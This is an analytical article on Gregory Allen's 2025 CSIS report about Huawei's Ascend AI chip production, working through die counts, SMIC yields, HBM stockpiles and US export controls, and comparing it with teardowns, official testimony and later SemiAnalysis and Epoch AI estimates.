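# CSIS and Gregory Allen on Huawei's Ascend chip output and leaks in US export controls

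## The March 2025 report and the parts an Ascend chip needs

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, designs a line of AI chips called Ascend. Since 2020 the United States has used export controls to limit how many Huawei can get made. Gregory C. Allen, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argued in a March 7, 2025 report, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, that the controls had leaked badly. Unnamed sources had told him that Huawei held more than 2 million pieces of Ascend silicon from TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, and about a year's supply of the memory those chips need. They also told him that SMIC, Huawei's contract chipmaker inside China, had acquired the US-built tools it was short of. Allen expected China to have millions of Ascend chips within a year or two.

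### Allen and his argument

Allen was director of CSIS's Wadhwani AI Center when the report appeared. In *DeepSeek*, his 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, he said his background was mainly in corporate strategy but included three years at the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. CSIS is a bipartisan think tank and takes no policy positions, so the report's judgments are his own. CSIS paid for the report out of general funds, with no direct sponsor.

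Allen has since left CSIS. CSIS named a new director for the center in November 2025, and Allen was a senior adviser when he testified to a Senate subcommittee that December. He announced his departure in CSIS's April 2026 podcast episode *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*. He now runs Decision Tree Research, an independent research firm he founded, according to his SEMICON Taiwan speaker biography, *Mr. Gregory Allen*.

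In his Senate testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen credited export controls with helping to keep the United States ahead in AI, but called their implementation flawed. Someone who wants tighter enforcement has a reason to publicize leaks in the controls, which matters when the evidence comes from anonymous sources. His role in the debate over controls probably also explains why officials and people in the chip industry talk to him.

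The Chinese AI lab DeepSeek prompted the report by releasing its R1 model on January 20, 2025. Nvidia, the US company that dominates the AI chip market, lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day that month, and many commentators decided that export controls had failed. Allen partly agreed, because DeepSeek had reported training V3, an earlier model, on H800s, which Nvidia had adapted to stay below the first US thresholds. But he rejected the claim that DeepSeek had shown that large numbers of advanced chips were unnecessary. The widely quoted $5.6 million cost of V3 (about 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each) covered only the final, successful training run. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, had said in 2024 that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

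Allen arranged the report as 21 judgments. The first nine deal with DeepSeek and how hard it is to keep AI techniques secret. DeepSeek's advances were in algorithms and model design, and it published nearly all of them, so American labs could adopt them. Chinese labs could also learn from American ones, by training on the outputs of their models or by espionage. Allen reasoned that if techniques spread that easily, the more durable advantage lies in chips and data centers. Most of the remaining judgments concern Huawei and SMIC.

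Allen set two conditions for the controls to help the United States stay ahead. The country must prevent large-scale smuggling of AI chips, in practice Nvidia's, and must keep Huawei and SMIC from offering a viable Chinese alternative to the chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes. He considered both exceedingly difficult and wrote that controls could at best slow Chinese efforts.

Huawei is still well short of being a full substitute for Nvidia. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the number of chips each company produces by the performance of each chip, and estimate that Huawei's total is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Performance per chip depends on Huawei's design and the generation of factory tools used to make the chips. The number of chips, which Allen tried to estimate, depends on how many of each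 part Huawei can get.

### How a 910C comes together

The two relevant chips are the Ascend 910B and the larger Ascend 910C. Allen reported for CSIS that in DeepSeek's own tests, the 910C had roughly 60 percent of the performance of an Nvidia H100 for inference (running a finished AI model). DeepSeek found the Ascend chips unattractive for training new models.

Making a 910C starts with the design, which Huawei does through its subsidiary HiSilicon. Chip design has long been Huawei's strong point. The first Ascend 910 came out in 2019, a year before Nvidia began selling an AI chip of the same manufacturing generation, known as "7 nanometer". Smaller numbers mean newer processes, which pack more transistors into the same area.

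A foundry, or contract chipmaker, then makes the chip from the design. It starts with a wafer, a silicon disk 300 millimeters across, and builds circuits on it layer by layer. Lithography machines project the pattern, etching tools remove material, deposition tools add it, and inspection and metrology tools check for defects. The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and China has never been able to import one. SMIC makes its 7-nanometer chips with older deep-ultraviolet machines.

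The foundry's wafer holds a grid of logic dies, the rectangular pieces of silicon that do the computing. A 910B die is so large that only about 80 fit on a wafer, and many of those don't work. The share that work is called the yield. Defects land more or less at random across the wafer, so larger dies are more likely to contain one and tend to have lower yields.

A die can count as working even if part of it is damaged, because a manufacturer can often switch off that part and sell the rest. Researchers at CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed technical documents for the chips and for more than 20 server products. They found 30 to 32 active computing cores in the first-generation 910 and 20 to 25 in the 910B. They suggested that either SMIC's defects were forcing Huawei to disable cores, or Huawei had designed a smaller die with fewer cores to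 fit more dies on each wafer.

Allen used a die area of about 666 square millimeters, while CSET gives 456 for the first generation's main die. That difference makes the second explanation hard to sustain in that form. Huawei might still have dropped some cores to make room for on-chip memory, which grew substantially between the two generations. But if Huawei routinely sells dies with cores switched off, a yield figure is hard to interpret without knowing which dies count as good.

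CSET also describes the 910B as made by SMIC, while Allen's sources said TSMC had made millions of the dies. This is weaker evidence against Allen than it looks, because a specification sheet lists core counts and clock speeds but doesn't usually identify the manufacturer. Huawei also had good reason not to advertise a foreign foundry that US law barred it from using.

An Ascend chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the logic. The best 910B has four stacks, which together hold 64 gigabytes and deliver up to 1,600 gigabytes a second. Huawei rates the same chip at 400 trillion operations a second, so its cores can do about 250 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Even with HBM, the logic often waits for data, and with ordinary memory it would wait far longer. According to Allen's sources, Huawei's HBM stockpile came mostly from Samsung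 of South Korea. The Chinese companies CXMT and XMC are working on a domestic supply.

The last step is packaging, which SiliconANGLE's *US places new set of export restrictions on advanced chips* (2025) defines as the technology for assembling several silicon dies into one processor. In Allen's account, packaging a 910C means joining two 910B logic dies with their HBM. Huawei sells the finished package, so packages are the unit to count when estimating how many chips the company can make. A million packages take more than 2 million good logic dies, because some packages fail, and each failure wastes two dies that had already passed their tests.

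Every conversion from dies to chips depends on whether the 910C uses two dies, and CSET's account differs slightly on this point. It says early Huawei documents listed 50 cores for the top 910C, about double the 910B, but later versions listed 24, the same as a single 910B. A 910C with 24 cores might need only one die, in which case the same number of dies would make up to twice as many chips, though weaker ones.

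A little arithmetic shows why a shortage at any one step holds back the whole line. Say Huawei has D working logic dies and M stacks of HBM, each package takes m stacks, and a share y of packages survive assembly. The number of finished 910Cs is then

N = y × min(D/2, M/m).

With 1,000 good dies but memory for only 300 packages, Huawei can start 300. If a tenth of them fail, it ends up with 270 chips and 400 spare dies, and another thousand dies from TSMC would not increase its output. Packaging lines also have limited capacity, which would be a third term inside the formula's minimum. Similarly, a chip factory with plenty of lithography machines but too few etching tools produces only as many wafers as the etching tools can handle. Allen's sources described roughly this situation at SMIC before the extra tools arrived.

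### The controls, in order

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Five of them affect the parts above.

- 2020: BIS cut Huawei off from TSMC. It used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to goods made abroad with US technology. TSMC depends on American tools, so it had to stop making Huawei's chips even though it makes them in Taiwan.
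- October 7, 2022: BIS required licenses to send China AI chips above set performance thresholds, and put controls on certain chipmaking tools. Chips counted as restricted only if they exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia lowered the link speed and went on selling, which is where the H800 came from.
- October 2023: BIS changed the thresholds to catch the H800 and similar chips. It also put 13 Chinese organizations involved in AI chip development on the Entity List, its register of parties that need a license to receive controlled goods. Foundries got a list of warning signs to look for in customers' orders.
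- December 2, 2024: BIS put controls on HBM for the first time, along with more chipmaking tools. The HBM controls reach some memory made outside the United States, as the law firm Thompson Hine points out. This matters because Samsung is Korean.
- January 15, 2025: BIS announced the Foundry Rule. Foundries and packaging companies now needed a license to export advanced logic chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for vetted chip designers and for chips whose transistor count the foundry or an approved packaging company had checked.

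The Foundry Rule exists largely because US performance thresholds apply to the finished chip, while a foundry may only ever handle the dies. The 2023 guidance treated a chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign. The text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), explains that a customer could order a die just under that number and hire another company to package it into something over the legal limit. BIS had also concluded that some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors exceeded the limit. So it stopped relying on the customer's description and turned to two facts that manufacturers can check themselves, the process generation and the number of transistors in the final package.

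By then the 2020 cut-off had been in force for more than four years, and Huawei already had the TSMC dies that Allen wrote about.

### Smuggled Nvidia chips are a different leak

Allen's two conditions correspond to two separate leaks in the chip controls, which people often discuss as one problem.

One leak in the export controls is the smuggling of finished Nvidia chips. Allen wrote for CSIS that by mid-2024 journalists at The Information had interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. The estimates have grown since. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity ended up in China. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, senators pressed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on how many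 chips had been smuggled. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) treats the question as still open.

Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in other countries and use them over the internet. US rules allowed this until recently, but the Commerce Department moved to close that gap in November 2026, according to McQue (2026) in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*.

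Smuggling and renting Nvidia chips give Chinese AI companies more computing power but do not increase Huawei's Ascend output. That output rises only when Huawei or SMIC obtains inputs such as logic dies from TSMC, HBM from Korea, and etching and inspection tools from the United States. Customs seizures of Nvidia servers don't block those inputs, and the Foundry Rule doesn't stop the servers from being smuggled. Estimates of China's total AI computing power should therefore include both kinds of leak, while estimates of Huawei's production, like Allen's, should exclude the Nvidia chips.

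The same customer can still use both supplies. Allen thought DeepSeek might train its models on Nvidia chips already in China and then run them on a much larger cluster of 910Cs.

The foreign inputs also differ in how long they last. Huawei can use a TSMC die or a stack of Samsung memory only once, so a stockpile of either is enough for a fixed number of chips. An etching tool can process wafers for years, as long as SMIC can maintain it. The TSMC dies account for most of the chips Huawei could assemble soon after March 2025, but the tools matter more for production in later years.

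## Interviews and wafer arithmetic: how CSIS reached its figures

Allen got most of his inputs from interviews and multiplied them to reach his figures. Officials and people in the chip industry told him how many dies Huawei held, what share of SMIC's dies worked and how many wafers SMIC expected to process. The inputs are much harder to check than the arithmetic, because CSIS doesn't name the people who supplied them.

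| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 910B dies TSMC made for Huawei | more than 2 million | Government officials |
| 910Cs that survive packaging | about 75 percent | Industry sources |
| Huawei's HBM stockpile | at least a year of expected production | Industry sources |
| Area of a 910B die | 665.61 mm² | No source given, but it matches a published die photograph |
| Dies per wafer | about 80 | CSIS's calculation |
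| SMIC's yield on 910B dies | about 20 percent | One source, with later support from "industry sources" |
| SMIC's 7-nanometer capacity, early 2025 | 20,000 wafers per month (WPM) | No source given |
| Capacity expected by the end of 2025 | 50,000 WPM | Unnamed sources |
| 910Cs a month if SMIC made nothing else | 400,000, before packaging losses | CSIS's calculation |
| Speed of a 910C at inference | about 60 percent of an H100 | Reports of DeepSeek's tests |

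### The TSMC stockpile

At two dies per 910C, the 2 million TSMC dies that government officials described to CSIS are enough for 1 million units. Industry sources said that roughly 75 percent of 910Cs survive packaging, which leaves

2,000,000 ÷ 2 × 0.75 = 750,000 working chips.

CSIS gave the figures of 1 million and 75 percent but didn't multiply them. The resulting figure of 750,000 chips comes from press coverage such as Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*.

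Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* objected that the 910C has only one compute die, and that TSMC had made an older Ascend die instead of the 910B's. Teardowns can test the claim about TSMC. Allen was right about the number of dies. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), Huawei's own paper on one of its AI systems, describes two identical dies in one package, sharing eight stacks of HBM. Each die has 24 of the cores that do most of the AI computation. That probably explains the count of 24 that CSET found in later 910C documents, which had seemed to indicate a single die.

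The calculation also assumes that all 2 million dies work. CSIS doesn't say whether the officials counted only tested dies or every die on the wafers. If half the dies were defective, the estimate of 750,000 chips would fall to 375,000.

A shortage of memory could lower the total further. CSIS says only that Huawei's HBM stockpile would cover a year or more of expected production, and doesn't give a number of stacks. Allen thought the supply would probably be enough for a million 910Cs, because Huawei had months of warning before the HBM controls took effect.

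A year's supply of memory may be much less than that. According to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025), the Financial Times reported that Huawei planned to make 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs in 2025. At eight memory stacks per 910C and four per 910B, that plan would need 2 million stacks, while a million 910Cs would need 8 million. If Allen's sources had a plan the size of Huawei's in mind, a year's memory would be enough for only a quarter of the million 910Cs that the TSMC dies allowed.

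### What SMIC could make

For production inside China, the calculation starts with the wafer. CSIS published only the result, about 80 dies, but a standard approximation gives the same number. For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area S,

dies per wafer ≈ πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S).

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. With a wafer diameter d of 300 mm and a die area S of 665.61 mm², the formula gives 106.2 − 25.8, or about 80 dies per wafer. Die area is the only input backed by public physical evidence. *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a photograph of a 910B die measuring 21.32 by 31.22 mm.

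A source told CSIS that about 16 of the 80 dies on each wafer are fully functional, a 20 percent yield. Those 16 dies make eight pairs, of which about six survive packaging as working 910Cs.

CSIS then supposed that SMIC reached 50,000 WPM and used all of it for Ascend dies:

- 50,000 wafers × 80 = 4 million dies a month
- 4 million × 0.20 = 800,000 good dies
- 800,000 ÷ 2 = 400,000 910Cs, before packaging losses

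CSIS took the calculation no further. It said that packaging would reduce the number and that it didn't know how much HBM Huawei had. Applying the 75 percent survival rate from the stockpile calculation gives 300,000 a month, or 3.6 million a year.

That is a ceiling, and Allen called full allocation unlikely. SMIC has other customers, and Huawei needs the same production lines for its phones, laptops and telecommunications equipment. Gao and Wu (2024), in *China’s chip advances stall as U.S. curbs hit Huawei AI Product*, reported that Huawei needs tens of millions of phone processors a year and was aiming for hundreds of thousands of Ascends. If it needs 30 million phone chips a year, each 1 cm², and the yield is 60 percent, those alone would take about 6,500 WPM, a third of SMIC's capacity when Allen was writing.

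The share of capacity that goes to Ascend changes the answer more than anything else:

| Capacity (WPM) | Share for Ascend | Yield | Working 910Cs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 100 percent | 20 percent | 3.6 million |
| 50,000 | 100 percent | 40 percent | 7.2 million |
| 50,000 | 10 percent | 20 percent | 360,000 |
| 50,000 | 10 percent | 40 percent | 720,000 |
| 20,000 | 10 percent | 20 percent | 144,000 |

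All five rows assume unlimited HBM. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* runs the same hypothetical with its own inputs and gets tens of millions of Ascend dies a year at full allocation.

Huawei's reported plan for 2025 roughly indicates a realistic share of SMIC's capacity. The plan requires about 570,000 good dies, allowing for packaging losses on the 910Cs. If SMIC made them all at a 20 percent yield, it would need about 3,000 wafers per month, or 15 percent of its early-2025 capacity. The share would be lower if Huawei used any TSMC dies.

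The 50,000 WPM figure is also a target, and CSIS couldn't fully explain it. SMIC had said publicly that its two advanced plants would have a combined maximum of 85,000 WPM, split evenly, which is 42,500 for the plant that makes 7-nanometer chips. Allen wrote that SMIC might be planning to use the other plant as well, or might have found a way to fit more production into the first. SMIC expected to reach 50,000 only at the end of 2025, so the annual totals at that capacity could apply to 2026 at the earliest.

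### Is the yield 20 percent or 40?

SMIC's yields are low partly because it uses older lithography machines. Gao and Wu explain that with these machines, Chinese chipmakers have to expose the same layer up to four times, and each extra step can cause misalignment or defects.

Sources disagree about how low the yield is. On February 24, 2025, less than two weeks before Allen's report, the Financial Times reported that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips was close to 40 percent, up from 20 percent a year earlier. Huawei was aiming for 60 percent, and the improvement had made its Ascend line profitable for the first time. Industry sources told CSIS that the 40 percent figure was wrong and that the yield was still 20 percent. Allen suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted dies that work at reduced performance.

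The wording of the reports gives him some support. The Financial Times, quoted in Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 910C chip reportedly achieves yield rates equal to NVIDIA H100*, defined yield as the percentage of "functional" chips. Daily Sabah's *US curbs bite, but Huawei aims high with 2025 AI chip plan* (2024), a Reuters story, counted only "fully functional" ones and gave about 20 percent for the 910C. An earlier Korean report also gave 20 percent, but for the 910B. In *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*, Tom's Hardware guessed that that figure counted only flawless dies, and that Huawei could sell many of the others at lower performance.

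A looser definition of "functional" can explain why the Financial Times's figure was higher than Allen's, but it can't explain the doubling the newspaper reported unless the earlier 20 percent came from a stricter count.

The photographed die has 25 cores, but some 910B models have as few as 20 active, including the one listed in *Ascend to Science* (2026). Huawei therefore sells dies with some cores switched off, which seems to conflict with CSIS's remark that Huawei's customers have little demand for degraded chips.

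A rough calculation shows how much this could change the yield. Suppose that 20 percent of dies have no defects, that defects land at random, and that cores fill half of the die (an assumption for illustration). Then about 36 percent of dies would have at least 24 working cores and no damage elsewhere, which is enough for the 910C in Huawei's paper. About 45 percent would have at least 20 working cores and no damage elsewhere, enough for the weaker 910Bs. Two people could therefore truthfully report yields of 20 and 40 percent for the same wafers if only one of them counted usable dies with defective cores.

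SMIC's phone chips offer another test. The simplest yield model assumes that defects land independently and that any defect ruins a die. The yield is then

Y = exp(−A × D),

where A is the die's area in square centimeters and D is the average number of defects per square centimeter. For a 910B die of 6.66 cm², a 20 percent yield implies D of about 0.24. A 1 cm² phone chip with the same defect density should yield about 79 percent. CSIS puts SMIC's actual phone-chip yield at 50 to 70 percent, so its own two figures don't fit the model. A 40 percent Ascend yield fits even worse, because phone chips should then yield 87 percent.

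Real defects tend to cluster. Several may land on one die, which leaves more of the other dies untouched, and *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* warns that the simple model is far too pessimistic about large chips for this reason. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022) uses a common alternative,

Y = (1 + AD/c)^(−c),

where a smaller c means heavier clustering. With c between 1 and 2, a 20 percent Ascend yield goes with 62 to 71 percent for a 1 cm² phone chip, which overlaps the upper part of CSIS's range. A 40 percent Ascend yield goes with 82 to 85 percent, well outside it. Spare circuits could also narrow the gap. An Ascend die consists largely of repeated cores, so it can probably survive more defects than a phone chip can.

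The phone-chip comparison therefore supports Allen's number, although the phone-chip yield also comes from CSIS and may be wrong in the same way. Twenty percent is probably about right for fully working dies but too low for dies that Huawei can sell. CSIS's source described the good dies as having no defects that hurt performance, a description that might already include some dies with a core switched off.

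Other estimates leave the 910C's yield uncertain. The broker Mizuho put it at about 30 percent in May 2025, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Reuters gave about 50 percent for the 910B and 20 percent for the 910C, which is odd if the two chips use the same die. Perhaps the 20 percent figure was for finished packages. If Huawei joined pairs of dies without testing them first, half the dies worked and three quarters of the packages survived assembly, about 19 percent of 910Cs would work. Manufacturers usually do test first, so this is only a guess.

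Huawei's next design suggests that yield remained a problem. Epoch AI reports that the Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship for 2026, uses two dies of about 400 mm² instead of two of about 665 mm², probably to improve yield. With the defect density implied by Allen's 20 percent yield, the simple model gives about 54 good dies per wafer at the smaller size, up from 16. But Huawei would also gain a lot from smaller dies if yield started at 40 percent.

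Allen expected SMIC's yield to rise well above 20 percent as the company installed more inspection tools and its engineers learned from higher production. He didn't expect it to match TSMC's best yields.

### From chips to usable computing power

If a 910C runs at 60 percent of an H100's speed, 750,000 of them would handle about as much inference as 450,000 H100s. But the 60 percent figure is secondhand. xpu.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* traces it to reports that are no longer online, and adds that the H100 can run twice as fast in a lower-precision format, FP8. The Huawei paper describes using 8-bit integers instead of FP8.

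Allen thought the chips were less attractive than the 60 percent figure suggests, because of their software and the difficulty of connecting them. Nvidia's customers write programs with its CUDA software, which has had years of investment. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. Industry sources told CSIS that DeepSeek had evaluated CANN very negatively and thought Ascend was years away from being a viable alternative. Even some Huawei employees had found it "difficult and unstable to use," according to the Financial Times. Allen cited Google, which needed two to three years to benefit much from moving its AI work from Nvidia's chips to its own.

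The Chinese magazine Caijing reported that Ascends were the chips in China most likely to be underused. A Beijing investor told the Financial Times that the bottleneck was making the chips work together in a cluster, not getting hold of them. If so, chip counts overstate what Huawei's customers can do, at least until the engineering improves. Allen still considered a million-chip Ascend cluster a credible possibility.

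He forecast "millions of chips within the next year or two" in response to a question from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, about whether China could get that many. The forecast is easier to meet if 910Bs count, because each needs only one die and the TSMC stockpile alone could supply enough for close to 2 million.

Two million working 910Cs would be much harder. TSMC dies would cover 750,000 of them, so SMIC would have to supply dies for the other 1.25 million. At six 910Cs per wafer over two years, that takes about 8,700 WPM, or 17 percent of the capacity SMIC hoped to have and 43 percent of what it had. Huawei would also need about 21 million stacks of HBM, assuming that the memory in failed packages is lost. On Allen's own figures, memory looks like the weakest part of the forecast.

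### How far unnamed sources can go

Interviews are a reasonable way to learn how many dies TSMC made. TSMC knows what it shipped, and Reuters reported that the company told the Commerce Department in autumn 2024 that it had found one of its chips in a Huawei product. Officials could have taken the 2 million figure from records, but CSIS doesn't say that they did, and Allen wrote "If true" before drawing his conclusion from the figure. An unnamed Taiwanese official told the New York Times that the chips had ended up with Huawei, which supports the claim that they were diverted but not the number.

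Yield is harder to learn from interviews. Huawei and SMIC have the measurements, while a supplier or competitor may know only what people in the industry are saying. Anonymous accounts that agree may also all originate with one person, so Reuters's 20 percent figure doesn't necessarily confirm Allen's. Huawei and SMIC didn't answer Reuters, and Fortune (2025) got no immediate response from Huawei about the CSIS report.

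Even a well-placed and honest source could only tell Allen what SMIC planned for its expansion. Allen repeated the target of 50,000 wafers per month to Congress in April 2025, but his written testimony did not include the number of TSMC dies or the yield.

Outsiders can check some of this without knowing who talked to Allen. They can open Ascend chips to see who made the dies and the memory, and TSMC's records would show how many dies it shipped. SMIC's yield would still be hard to determine even then, because only the chips that worked are sold.

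## Teardowns, supply-chain models and official statements: how the figures compare

TechInsights, an Ottawa company that takes chips apart to find out who made them, provided the most direct check on Allen's claims. TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had completed its first analyses of the 910C. In October, Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had found TSMC dies in multiple samples, along with parts from the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix. The memory was HBM2E, an older generation, according to GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung’*.

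The teardown shows that Huawei used foreign parts, but not how many. TechInsights could identify only the parts in the chips it had, and Bloomberg referred to "at least some" 910Cs. If SMIC had made the dies for half of all 910Cs, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that three randomly chosen samples all contained TSMC dies.

According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the die was the same one TechInsights had analyzed in October 2024, and that TSMC had since stopped making and shipping it. If so, Huawei was drawing on a stockpile. SK Hynix said it had ended all dealings with Huawei in 2020, and Samsung said it complies with export rules. Both statements could be true if Huawei got the memory through other companies.

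### Two very different numbers from Washington

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary in charge of BIS, gave a much lower figure than Allen's sources when he testified on June 12, 2025, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget* (2025) hearing. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him as saying that Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000."

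That is hard to reconcile with the TSMC stockpile government officials had described to Allen, which was enough for about 750,000 working 910Cs. Perhaps Kessler meant only what SMIC could make in China. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025), he was also answering lawmakers who worried that China was gaining ground, though he warned them against "a false sense of security."

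A far higher official estimate appeared six months later. The House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted a news report on the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. According to that report, officials had considered estimates that Huawei's capacity for 910Cs would rise to "a few million" in 2026. Official figures need as much caution as Allen's anonymous ones, because a low number made the controls look effective and a high one made it easier to justify selling Nvidia chips to China.

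### Counting the parts

SemiAnalysis modeled Huawei's output from its supply of parts. In September 2025 it estimated that Huawei had shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. It considered the 200,000 figure badly wrong.

SemiAnalysis also counted more than 2.9 million TSMC dies, so Allen's figure of "more than 2 million" looks low. Those dies could account for nearly all the chips Huawei shipped. The chips in SemiAnalysis's two-year total contain about 2 to 2.2 million dies, but Huawei would have used 2.6 to 3 million to make them if only 75 percent of packages survived assembly, as Allen's sources said of the 910C. SMIC may therefore have supplied very few of the dies in chips finished in those years, although SemiAnalysis thinks it supplied some and expected the TSMC dies to last until mid-2026.

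SemiAnalysis counted 13 million stacks of HBM memory that reached China. Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the HBM controls and the compliance deadline. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so the count supports Allen's guess that Huawei had enough memory for a million of them. Epoch AI, in the full report behind Somala and Bye's summary, assumes that 80 percent of the stacks went to Huawei. That would be 10.4 million, which is enough for a million 910Cs but slightly short of the 11.6 million needed to use all 2.9 million TSMC dies in 910Cs.

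Huawei itself planned lower output, according to people familiar with its plans who spoke to Bloomberg. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, Gulf News' syndicated copy of the story, gives up to 1 million dies for 2025 and 1.6 million for 2026. The 2026 plan was for 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a new chip with four, so the 1.6 million dies would make 700,000 finished chips. In 2025 Huawei expected to have about 300,000 910Cs. If the remaining 400,000 dies all went into single-die 910Bs, that year's total would also be 700,000 chips. Mizuho forecast the same number for 2025, according to TechNode.

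These totals are close to SemiAnalysis's 805,000, but SemiAnalysis's total includes more than twice as many 910Cs. The difference between dies and packages can't explain that gap.

Huawei's revenue provides a rough check on these estimates. Its AI chips brought in $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. That is about $9,300 per chip if Huawei sold 805,000, or $37,500 if it sold 200,000. The higher price is close to the roughly $40,000 that Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's far more powerful B300, so Kessler's figure of 200,000 looks too low to match Huawei's sales. But at $20,000 per chip, which Epoch AI assumes for a newer Ascend, the same revenue would mean 375,000 chips, close to the plan the Financial Times had reported. The revenue might not include chips that Huawei kept for its own cloud business.

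Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, 800,000 units, is almost identical to SemiAnalysis's. It doesn't independently confirm that figure, because Epoch AI takes its Huawei sales volumes from other analysts.

### Where the 2026 chips get their memory

For 2026, Epoch AI did its own modeling, matching each chip to a source of memory. Its median estimate is 1.5 million units:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
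|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The 950PR and 950DT use the same logic dies but different memory. A model answering a request first processes the prompt, which takes a lot of computation for each byte of memory it reads. It then writes the answer piece by piece, rereading its weights each time, so memory speed matters more. Huawei built the 950PR for the first stage, with memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, and saves scarce HBM for the 950DT, whose memory delivers 4 terabytes a second.

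Epoch AI infers the 950PR's memory type partly from a purported photograph, in which the memory modules are too far from the logic to be HBM. The 750,000-unit figure comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. Epoch AI supports its total by citing a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because half of the total already depends on Huawei's reported plans.

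The 910C figure starts from the 10.4 million stacks that Epoch AI thinks Huawei obtained. From these it subtracts the memory in about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs made in late 2024 and 2025:

- 300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8 = 6.08 million stacks in working chips
- 6.08 million ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks used, if 80 percent of packages survive
- 10.4 million − 7.6 million = 2.8 million stacks left
- 2.8 million ÷ 8 × 0.8 = 280,000 more working 910Cs

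Epoch AI adds 150,000 because smuggled memory used in 2025 would have left that much more of the stockpile for 2026. The remainder depends heavily on when Huawei started drawing on the stockpile. If all the chips in SemiAnalysis's totals for 2024 and 2025 had used memory from the stockpile, the same method would leave enough for only about 60,000 910Cs.

Stockpiled and smuggled HBM support 510,000 of the 1.5 million units, or about a third. They support a larger share of the computing power because the 910C has higher rated performance than the 950. Epoch AI rates the 950 at about half an H100, and the same method puts the 910C at about 0.8 of an H100. This foreign memory therefore supports about 44 percent of Huawei's 2026 computing power.

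The smuggled part is the least certain. Epoch AI estimated it from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte and called the result highly speculative. If the price were $30, the estimate of 230,000 units that depend on smuggling would fall by half, and the total would be just under 1.4 million.

Huawei's 1.5 million units are equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's by this measure. Within Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the share is at most 6 percent.

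### Why the forecasts for 2026 disagree

SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 was only 250,000 to 300,000 chips. It expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025, assumed no smuggling, and estimated that CXMT could make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's estimate for chips with Chinese HBM is nearly the same, at 240,000, although it assumes four stacks per chip instead of eight. Almost all of the difference between the two overall forecasts comes from the leftover stockpile, smuggling and the 950PR. SemiAnalysis dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models or for serving them at scale.

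Estimates of Chinese HBM production are uncertain. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) guessed that Chinese companies could make enough HBM for about 600,000 AI chips in 2026, across all chip designers, not only Huawei. Epoch AI's estimate was much lower, partly because it treated CXMT's planned capacity as a year-end level and allowed five months from starting a wafer to finishing a chip. Those two assumptions cut its estimate by a factor of four.

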